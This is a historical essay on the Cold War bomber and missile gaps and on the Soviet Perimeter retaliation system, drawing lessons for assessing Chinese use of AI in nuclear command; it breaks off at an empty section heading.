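The Air Force claimed in 1956 that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, about three times the CIA's revised figure. It had an obvious interest in a high number because its chief of staff had asked for six more wings of long-range jet bombers, or about 300 B-52s, and a Soviet lead was the best argument for buying them. The Air Force also supplied much of the information for the joint estimates. In 1957 the board that drafted those estimates planned its timetable around the services' quarterly revisions because its only firm Air Force figures were already out of date.

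A service that has to survive a surprise attack also has an honest reason for pessimism, since it will worry more about missing 50 real bombers than about counting 50 that don't exist. The higher estimate was sometimes the better one. In 1959 most agencies thought Bison production had fallen to about one a month, while the Air Force said two, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a briefing by Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. The CIA later put 1960 output at slightly under two a month.

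The CIA's estimates were also too high at times. In April 1956 Dulles prepared a briefing for Symington's subcommittee, the CIA's *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), which put the Soviet force at about 90 heavy bombers and forecast 700 by mid-1959. The CIA's own production table, published three months later, adds up to only 61 built by the end of March.

Symington, a Missouri Democrat with presidential ambitions, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. His subcommittee heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions. It found that the Soviets had more jet heavy bombers than the United States, were building them faster, and would have the stronger long-range air force by 1958–60 unless American plans changed. It also accused the government of underestimating Soviet progress and keeping the public poorly informed.

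The hearings turned a hedged secret forecast into a public charge. Dulles's text warned that his figures assumed Soviet leaders would put substantial effort into air power, but the subcommittee's published findings omit that condition. Some of the findings were also out of date when they appeared in early 1957. According to the CIA's late evidence, Fili made fewer than ten Bisons in the first half of 1956, when the US Air Force took delivery of 16 heavy bombers. The findings did acknowledge that the United States had several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet Union.

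One member, the Republican Leverett Saltonstall, refused to sign. In his *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (1957), he argued that American forces as a whole were superior and that the country "can never engage in a numbers race with Russia".

By then the fear had affected bomber production. In 1955, after weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power, the Air Force Secretary sped up the B-52 schedule by 35%, so that 500 aircraft would be ready in 1958 instead of 1959. In 1956 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, raised the goal from 17 to 20 a month. The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, reported in June that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, wanted $3.8 billion more.

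Senate Democrats proposed an extra $1.16 billion for the Air Force, and Republicans countered with $500 million. *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, from Papers Past, reports that Wilson called the Democrats' effort "phony" and described the Bison as vastly inferior to the B-52. The Senate voted nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, according to The Press's *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956). That sum was for the Air Force as a whole, so the amount added for B-52s was smaller.

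The Joint Chiefs of Staff were also divided over how many B-52s to buy and, according to their official history, passed the question to Secretary of Defense Wilson in June 1956. He sent their whole plan back because it cost too much. The estimate sped up production and made the Senate more willing to spend, but it met resistance from Wilson and President Eisenhower, who wanted to hold spending down.

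### Photographs and better counting

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Within a week its pilots had flown over the country five times and photographed the Fili plant on one of those flights. Since 20 June they had also photographed nine long-range bomber bases there and in Eastern Europe, and found no Bisons at any of them. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that this did not by itself settle the question of production, since the bombers could have been somewhere else. But the Soviet air force would have found it hard to hide almost 100 Bisons.

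The U-2 photographs only partly explain the end of the bomber gap, though they usually get the credit. The CIA's production analysts had reached their figure of 27 Bisons by 25 June, before any U-2 had crossed the Soviet border, partly because observers had seen so few at the plant. The further cut, to about 35 by mid-1956, rested on evidence that arrived between 25 June and 20 July. The analysts did not name the source of that evidence, which may have included the first U-2 flights.

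Long-range forecasts took much longer to come down. In May 1957 the official forecast for mid-1960 was still about 800 heavy bombers. The agencies had expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957, but could find only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. In CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the drafting board conceded that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates". The board thought it could agree on a lower current count straight away, but it advised against a quick correction because it wanted several more months of evidence before revising the forecast and preferred to publish all the military figures together.

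That revision came in November 1957, in CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962*, and a much lower estimate followed in 1958. President Eisenhower's son John, who worked on the White House staff, compared the two in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

| Year | Forecast in 1954 | Forecast in 1956 | Forecast in 1957 | Forecast in 1958 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
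| 1957 | – | 220 | 90–150 | – | 65–85 in units |
| 1958 | – | – | 150–250 | 100–125 | – |
| 1959 | about 100 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 | under 200 built |
| 1960 | – | 800 | – | – | under 200 built |

The columns are not perfectly comparable because the 1954 forecast covered only jets, while those of 1957 and 1958 included tankers. "Under 200" is an upper limit, based on the fewer than 100 Bisons ever built and the about 100 Bears that stayed in service through the Cold War. Even so, forecasters clearly did best in 1954, before the air display, and in 1958, after they had concluded that Soviet leaders had probably given up on a rapid build-up.

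The White House used the U-2 photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, a chapter from Pedlow and Welzenbach's *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (1998). But the flights were secret, so officials could not tell most of Congress why estimates of Soviet bombers had dropped. Some members suspected that someone had rigged either the old estimates or the new ones. In 1957 Wilson cut the B-52 production goal from 20 a month to 15 and said publicly that American intelligence had overestimated Soviet production.

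### Capacity and intention

As is usually said, analysts mistook what the Soviet Union could build for what it intended to build, but they were less naive than that suggests. In the foreword to the March 1956 estimate, they called their evidence incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and said they had therefore also relied on judgements about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They assumed that those leaders would feel obliged to threaten American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do it, and so would put great effort into long-range bombers.

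Each step was reasonable to an American planner, but Soviet leaders seem to have thought differently. They never considered the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles, which led Americans to worry about a missile gap. The analysts had listed a shift to missiles among the reasons their estimate might need revision. Without evidence about Soviet intentions, they could not judge how much weight to give that possibility, so their published figure assumed that the Soviet government wanted bombers.

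The foreword described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and was likely to acquire, but disclaimed any confidence that it would have them. The conclusions, one page later, dropped these caveats and said that the Soviet Union "will have" 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. The summary of Saalman's survey of Chinese AI likewise states the findings more confidently than the survey itself does.

Someone reading Chinese research papers as evidence of deployment could easily repeat the mistake. Like the floor plan of Plant No. 23, a paper on recognising radar targets with deep learning shows what an institution might be able to produce. For the work to reach a nuclear warning centre, a commander has to want it, engineers have to adapt it to real sensors, and officers have to trust it enough to install it. Counting papers and assuming these steps have happened is similar to estimating bomber numbers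 from a production acceleration curve.

The 1956 forecasts gave numbers and dates, so the agencies could see within a year that the forecasts were wrong. Analysts could make claims about Chinese AI testable in the same way by stating what they expect to find, such as contracts for a particular warning centre or training manuals for its operators, and by when.

The analogy with the bomber gap is imperfect for early warning, because Beijing has published its intention to improve its systems. AI in Chinese warning systems is therefore more likely than a fleet of 700 Soviet bombers ever was. Reasoning from capacity would be most misleading for launch automation, because almost any nuclear-armed state could build a crude version, including the United States, which has chosen not to.

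## The missile gap and the US missile build-up

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1961 or 1962. In mid-1961 it had four ICBM launchers. By then a "missile gap" had been an issue in a presidential election, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, nearly all of them after its own agencies had withdrawn the forecast. The record only partly supports the common claim that the missile gap proves a mistaken estimate of a rival can drive an American arms programme.

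### Five hundred missiles from four launches

The Soviet Union announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and on 3 November it launched a much heavier one. By December American intelligence knew of four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried the satellites. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special National Intelligence Estimate, treated the first two launches as the start of missile testing, but the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought they had mainly tested satellite vehicles and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not begun.

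The estimate nonetheless forecast that the Soviet Union would have ten prototype missiles by some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The analysts chose these quantities for convenience, then estimated the dates from how fast Soviet industry could build missiles and launch sites and how fast the army could train crews. A footnote in the next year's estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, says that 100 and 500 "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The same document acknowledges that the agencies had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

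Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan offers a less innocent explanation for the number. Air Force Intelligence had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their American targets, and had forecast roughly that many. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, it applied the same number to missiles. The footnotes describe the figures as arbitrary but don't explain who chose them, so they don't settle whether he is right. On either account, 500 began as an assumption, and people who never saw the footnotes mistook it for a finding.

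The forecast was also hard to disprove. That November, the CIA (1958) admitted that the early stages of a Soviet programme would probably be too small for American intelligence to detect, whether the Soviets were aiming for ten missiles or 500. An analyst who found nothing could therefore keep the forecast for a few years, though the Soviets could not have hidden 500 missiles indefinitely.

### From a secret report to a campaign issue

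In the spring of 1957 the National Security Council commissioned a study of fallout shelters and civil defence. H. Rowan Gaither chaired the study, and its more than 90 participants turned it into a review of whether the country could survive a nuclear war. The Gaither Report reached the council on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the report described the Soviet economy as a little over a third the size of the American one but growing faster, and Soviet spending on arms and heavy industry as already equal to America's.

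The panel mainly feared that by 1959 or 1960 Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, on the ground. Most of its advice on this point was to counter the threat with better warning and with bombers that were more dispersed and quicker to take off. But it also recommended many more American missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), a planning memo written three months later, lists the Gaither recommendation of 600 ICBMs first among its reasons for the size of the future force.

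Members of the National Security Council thought publishing the report's timetable would be dangerous because of the effect on allies. But The Washington Post described the report that December, under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". The public learned the panel's conclusions but not the estimates behind them or the reservations attached to those estimates.

Senator Stuart Symington, whose hearings had publicised the bomber gap, took up missiles in the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told him he had heard from the Air Force that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington brought Lanphier to a meeting with Allen Dulles, the agency's director, whose staff had counted six ICBM tests. According to Kaplan, Lanphier thought this was too low, because in Convair's experience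 a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, and the Soviets were thought to be about to field 100 missiles.

His reasoning was sound, but it equally supported the opposite conclusion, that the forecast was wrong. A committee investigated his claim and found no evidence for it. The committee guessed that his contacts had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington still gave Eisenhower a letter on 29 August warning that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

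Two weeks earlier John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for re-election, had used the phrase "missile gap". Military Wiki gives this as the phrase's first recorded use. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that classified intelligence projected up to 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. A few months later even the Air Force forecast only 800 Soviet missiles for 1963.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the statement as fact in papers that June. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Beijing has made no comparable boast about AI in its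 nuclear command, so a future alarm would have to arise without such encouragement.

Dissenting views tended to get lost as the estimates circulated. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, including RAND, the think tank that did much of the Air Force's strategic analysis. RAND's strategists then saw only Air Force figures or SAC's even higher ones. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which they thought was generous, and had no way of knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

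Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, and said on television that October that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles for part of a two-hour meeting on 23 July, although Kennedy is reputed to have spoken without knowing the secret evidence. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

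Kennedy was not necessarily lying about a missile gap, because as a candidate he could reasonably have believed the CIA's forecast. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency was then forecasting 150 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. In late 1957 the United States had been planning to have about 65 missiles in 1961, so the CIA's forecast implied a gap and the Army and Navy's did not.

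### Thirty-six footnotes

The forecasts had already begun to fall. In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft compared Soviet testing with its own earlier prediction. It had expected 20 to 30 launches since the previous November, but there had been 15. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in a once-secret CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint, describe this as the turning point. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the agencies had earlier suspected a crash programme.

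The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the estimate of February 1960, followed the panel and forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's forecast for that date, 185, was within the range, but it dissented on the later years. It expected 640 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450, because its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence. He also rated the Soviet missile's performance higher, but the disagreement was mostly about Soviet aims.

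By August the agencies had given up on a single forecast. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which carries 36 dissenting footnotes, sets out three illustrative programmes that would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, the director of central intelligence the middle one, and the Air Force the highest. The State Department and two Pentagon offices took positions between the middle and highest programmes.

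None of these agencies had found a missile base. A working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force answered that American spy planes had not yet covered much of the Soviet Union. SAC's intelligence officers went further and gave briefings about missiles hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed, arguing that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

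The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates of the Soviet missile force, but they had as much of a budgetary motive as the Air Force did. A small Soviet force would weaken the Air Force's case for thousands of ICBMs and leave more money for the other services. Other officials discounted the low estimates partly for that reason. Rejecting every estimate that served its author's budget would have meant rejecting the most accurate one as well as the least accurate.

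### What Eisenhower could not publish

President Eisenhower was less worried than his critics because he knew how the bomber gap had ended. He had asked Andrew Goodpaster, his staff secretary, to find out what had happened to it, and Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had assumed a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower also had photographs from the U-2 spy plane and data from a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests. He could not reveal either, because the U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace and publishing the radar's results would have shown Moscow what the Americans could detect. He told Senator Symington only that his Air Force sources could not know everything that people at the top knew.

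Eisenhower's officials had to announce the conclusion and withhold the evidence. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably build, whereas earlier ones had described what they could theoretically build. This was an improvement, but it looked like a trick because Gates's predecessor had said only a year before that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by promising to find out why "the yardstick" had changed. At the same hearing Symington asked Dulles whether he didn't know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch or just didn't want to say. Dulles replied that his sources on failures were highly sensitive, and then that they provided little information on that point.

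Publishing the photographs might not have ended the argument. Bird and Bird observe that American intelligence had to prove there was no widespread deployment anywhere in an enormous country. The U-2 had not photographed Plesetsk in northern Russia, one of the most likely bases. Francis Gary Powers was supposed to do so on 1 May 1960, but the Soviets shot him down on the way, and the flights over their territory stopped. The Air Force had seen the U-2 photographs and was not persuaded, so Symington probably would not have been either.

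Eisenhower's officials had one argument they could make without revealing secrets. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, writes that they generally conceded a missile gap but denied a "deterrence gap". They argued that American forces were too numerous and varied for a single attack to destroy them, and that Soviet leaders knew this. Licklider thinks the question that mattered was whether a deterrence gap existed. The argument had little force in an election, perhaps because voters would have had to accept that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and not be troubled by it.

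### How satellites cut the estimate

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, succeeded in August 1960 on its fourteenth attempt. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though with less detail. A second mission photographed Plesetsk in December.

Other evidence accumulated over the winter. In October a new type of missile had exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. American analysts worked out from later tests that the Soviets were developing a successor to their first ICBM. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs.

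The agencies moved cautiously. In June, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and said this rested mainly on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgement about how much the agencies had probably missed. The Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force at least 120. The State Department preferred 75 to 125, and also wanted the document to give the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which it put at 200.

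Satellite photographs from that summer showed missile bases under construction. The bases closely resembled installations at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for and could rule out many suspected sites. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, although they had good coverage of only a little over half the territory where bases were likely (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50.

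The same photographs confirmed an earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The analysts had overestimated the number of ICBMs, however, because they had seen the first model perform well in tests and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The missile was too cumbersome for wide deployment, and its super-cooled fuel could not stay in it for long. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for the next model.

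The table compares successive forecasts with the number of launchers the CIA later concluded the Soviets had.

| Mid-year | Forecast of Aug. 1958 | Forecast of Feb. 1960 | Forecasts of Aug. 1960 (Army and Navy / CIA / Air Force) | Forecast of June 1961 | Forecast of Sept. 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers | US ICBMs at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 | about 12 |
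| 1961 | up to 500 | 140–200 | 50 / 150 / 200 | 50–100 | 10–25 | 4 | about 60 |
| 1962 | 500 | 250–350 | – | 100–200 | – | 38 | about 200 |
| 1963 | – | 350–450 | 200 / 400 / 700 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 | about 600 |

The 1958 column shows how many missiles the Soviets could field at some point in the year, while the later forecasts are for launchers, or missiles on them. The September 1961 figure of 10 to 25 is for that month. Even that estimate was too high, but the forecast for 1963 made at the same time was right.

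In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, former Senate intelligence staffer Greg Thielmann blames the gap mostly on a false comparison Americans made between the number of missiles the Soviets could possibly build and the number the United States planned to build. This fits the forecasts of 1957 and 1958 very well, but not the February 1960 estimate, when the agencies said outright that they were estimating what was probable and still came out at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. Kaplan's explanation fits that year better. He argues that the agencies had dropped the old numbers but still believed Soviet leaders wanted a large force aimed at the United States as soon as they could get one.

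### The gap closes in public

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing on 6 February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Official estimates still allowed for one as late as June. The newspapers printed the story immediately, and Kennedy, who had been president for less than three weeks, said it was too early to judge.

By the autumn the administration had a reason to speak openly, because it was confronting Khrushchev over Berlin and he was still seeking leverage from a missile force he did not have. Alsop published the gist of the September estimate four days after the agencies approved it. On 21 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first.

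Gilpatric did not mention satellites. Eisenhower's officials had also denied the gap without producing their evidence, and the Democrats had called them complacent or worse. People believed Gilpatric more readily because the Democrats were now withdrawing their own charge. If American officials ever overestimate China's use of AI in nuclear command, whether people believe a correction may likewise depend on who delivers it.

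### Why the build-up continued

The missile gap affected how many missile projects the US government paid for and how quickly, but it cannot have started the American missile programme, since work on Atlas was under way well before Sputnik. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet launches of 1957 with new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons at once. Within months of Sputnik, the Pentagon approved Minuteman, a smaller missile that crews could keep ready in underground silos. Eisenhower was planning for several hundred of them by the time he left office. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to double Minuteman production capacity and to speed up Polaris, the submarine-launched missile.

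Kennedy could have changed course after September 1961. General Curtis LeMay, by then the head of the Air Force, sent in his proposals for the missile and bomber forces of 1963–67 on 18 September, according to the State Department's *September 1961*, a list of documents from that month. Three days later the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs by about three-quarters. The government cancelled a planned train-based version of Minuteman, but it raised the planned number of Minutemen in silos, to 1,200 at one stage, before McNamara settled on 1,000 in late 1964. The last entered service in 1967.

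In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that the United States had more missiles than it needed because in 1961 it had to insure against what the Soviets might build. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would have built fewer. The September 1961 estimate lends him some support. It still projected that Moscow would want several hundred ICBMs and described a rate of 100 or even 150 new launchers a year as feasible from about 1963, but it made no forecast any further ahead. A silo takes years to plan and build, so officials had to place their orders before they could know how many missiles the Soviets would build.

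But the estimate's own numbers do not account for 1,000 missiles. Suppose the Soviets had 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 and then added 100 to 150 a year, as fast as the analysts thought feasible. Three years later they would have had between 375 and 575. Matching even the higher number would have taken little more than half the Minutemen the United States built, and it also had Polaris and a large bomber force. The figure of 1,000 is easier to explain if the Americans meant to fire two missiles at each Soviet launcher, which would require 750 to 1,150. This is a rough reconstruction, not McNamara's calculation, but it suggests that uncertainty about Soviet numbers was enough to justify 1,000 missiles only for a government that also wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet force, which reflects a wish for superiority more than a fear of falling behind.

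Bargaining with the Air Force also explains part of the number. According to the military writer John Gresham, General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, asked for 10,000 Minutemen, ten times what the country built. Against requests on that scale, McNamara could see 1,000 as a limit he had imposed. In an often-retold story, Kennedy asked him why he wanted 950 missiles when White House advisers thought 450 would do, and McNamara answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The story is second-hand and a little too neat, but it is consistent with what McNamara did.

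Kennedy's campaign promises help most to explain his first few months in office. He had spent two years accusing Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences, and he could hardly have cut the missile programme in the spring of 1961, even after McNamara's remark to reporters. Promises made in 1960 are a much weaker explanation for a decision in late 1964, when Johnson was president and the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. Thielmann thinks the interests of the Democrats and of the Air Force reinforced each other, which seems right as an explanation of how belief in the gap spread. It explains less about the missile force that followed, because by then the Democrats were in office and had to pay for it.

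The false estimate probably explains much of the speed of the build-up and some of its size. It cannot explain all of the missiles that the government ordered after September 1961, when officials knew that the Soviets were behind. The United States also had a reason to build Minuteman besides copying a Soviet weapon. The Gaither panel had worried that American forces would not survive an attack, and dispersing missiles in hardened silos was one way to address that, however many missiles the Soviets had. A president who accepted both the panel's reasoning and the lowest estimate of Soviet missiles could still have ordered some.

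American analysts also misjudged the later Soviet response. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that the estimates of the 1960s did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that this error lasted far longer than the belief in a missile gap. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

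## Copying, countering or ignoring a rival's suspected system

American governments wanted bombers and missiles long before anyone suspected a Soviet lead in them, and photographs eventually showed how few the Soviets had. They had no such earlier desire for AI in nuclear command, and photographs cannot show what a computer in a command bunker does. Three other Cold War episodes are closer to the Chinese case because Americans could not observe how the Soviet systems worked. These involved a scheme for retaliating after the Soviet leaders were dead, a line of air-defence sites that might have been able to stop missiles, and a plan to run the economy by computer.

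### How Perimeter worked

Popular accounts of Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", describe a machine that could fight a nuclear war by itself. Most of the system was a way of getting a message through. In the late 1960s a Soviet commission recommended that the country plan to absorb an American attack and then retaliate, so launch orders had to reach the silos after nuclear weapons had begun to explode. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure, relying heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter:

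1. Early-warning sensors report an attack, and the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, connects the top leaders by secure telephone.
2. The leaders can send a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it switches on the channels for launch orders, which do not work in peacetime.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders can then order retaliation or decide against it.
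4. If the leaders have gone silent, a reserve command post can issue the order. It must first establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post are lost.
5. Perimeter's command rockets take off and broadcast the order directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the rocket system in the last step, though most writers use the name for the whole arrangement.

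The Soviets rehearsed their Perimeter launch system on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a simulated war room in Leningrad sent part of the unlocking codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station signalled a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy missile there. That missile left its silo 40 minutes after the first launch and headed for a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the exercise appeared to be an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

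The sequence gives some protection against the kind of false alarm that people fear from AI in early warning. If a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, frightened leaders might send the preliminary command, but the reserve post would still have to detect explosions. RAND analysts nonetheless count the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. The safeguards would be weakest during a conventional war, when ordinary bombs could cut communications with Moscow and make one of the two conditions appear to be met.

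### What was left to people

Accounts differ on who or what made the decision at the reserve post. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the apparatus ran automatically. In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers deep in a bunker launch the command rockets. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had, but he concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

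The best testimony comes from interviews that John Hines conducted for a Pentagon contractor during and soon after the Soviet Union's collapse. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the interviewees' conflicting accounts. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that it existed but that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

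In *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that he had helped design an automatic Soviet launch system. It used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Surikov said his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry both approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of another general. If Surikov is right, the military turned down an automatic system that the arms industry wanted.

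A 1985 document quoted in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) supports him. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Party's military-industry department, complains that his colleagues had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov would probably have known if the system had already been built, so his complaint suggests that it had not.

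Perimeter, the standard example of launch automation, therefore probably fell just short of it. With both conditions met and no one left to call, an officer in the bunker might have had very little to decide, but the Soviet military seems to have wanted a person there.

Even with insiders' disclosures, an internal document and decades of research, experts still cannot say exactly what the operators of Russia's Dead Hand system could refuse to do. New evidence about buildings does little to answer that question. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on millions of procurement documents, and two other outlets published stories about the same bunker complex at Kosvinsky Kamen. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replied that Russia had not reactivated the system because it had never switched it off.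 He accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade at the complex, but saw nothing to suggest that the rules for launching had changed. An analyst who found construction at a Chinese command post could similarly infer, without evidence, that China had changed how it makes launch decisions.

### Why the United States built no equivalent

The United States could not have deliberately copied Perimeter during the Cold War, because it apparently did not know the system existed. The public learned of it on 8 October 1993, when Blair, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, described it in the New York Times. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details. The disclosure made so little lasting impression that UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009) reported much of it as news.

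Blair's article about Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand," appeared in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when a senator would have had trouble explaining why the United States needed a similar system. The lack of alarm about a "dead hand gap" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the United States would not match a suspected Chinese system. A demand to match Perimeter would have been much more likely if the article had appeared in 1983.

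The United States had its own answer to the same problem. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He calls this the American "version of the doomsday machine", with less technology and more people able to give the order. The United States did have some of the technology, though. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force kept missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast launch orders if other communications failed. Airborne command posts could also take over from headquarters on the ground. Perimeter therefore looks more like a different combination of the same elements than a Soviet lead.

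Chris McGuire, the former White House official, attributes the difference to Russian leaders' distrust of their own people. In ChinaTalk's discussion, he also called the Russian military less professional than the American one, whose crews train extensively to carry out a launch order and whose planners have prepared for an attack that kills the leadership.

Some of the design fits his explanation. The command rockets could fire missiles without local crews, so no local officer could block a launch by refusing. But the rockets could also transmit launch orders if the headquarters and cables between Moscow and the silos had been destroyed. Podvig emphasises this physical vulnerability and says little about disloyalty.

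Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, gave Wired a third explanation, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes. They said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy his ability to respond has a reason to launch on the first alarm. If he knows that retaliation is assured, he can wait to see whether the alarm is real. This explanation also involves distrust, but of overeager leaders rather than the reluctant subordinates McGuire has in mind.

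These motives could all have operated at once, and none of them involves matching an American system. McGuire probably concedes too much by describing Russia as having an automated launch decision. If Akhromeev did turn down the automatic trigger, the Soviet Union studied a working design closely and rejected it, despite having the strongest reasons of any state to build one. That would strengthen McGuire's case against an American version.

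### The call for an American dead hand

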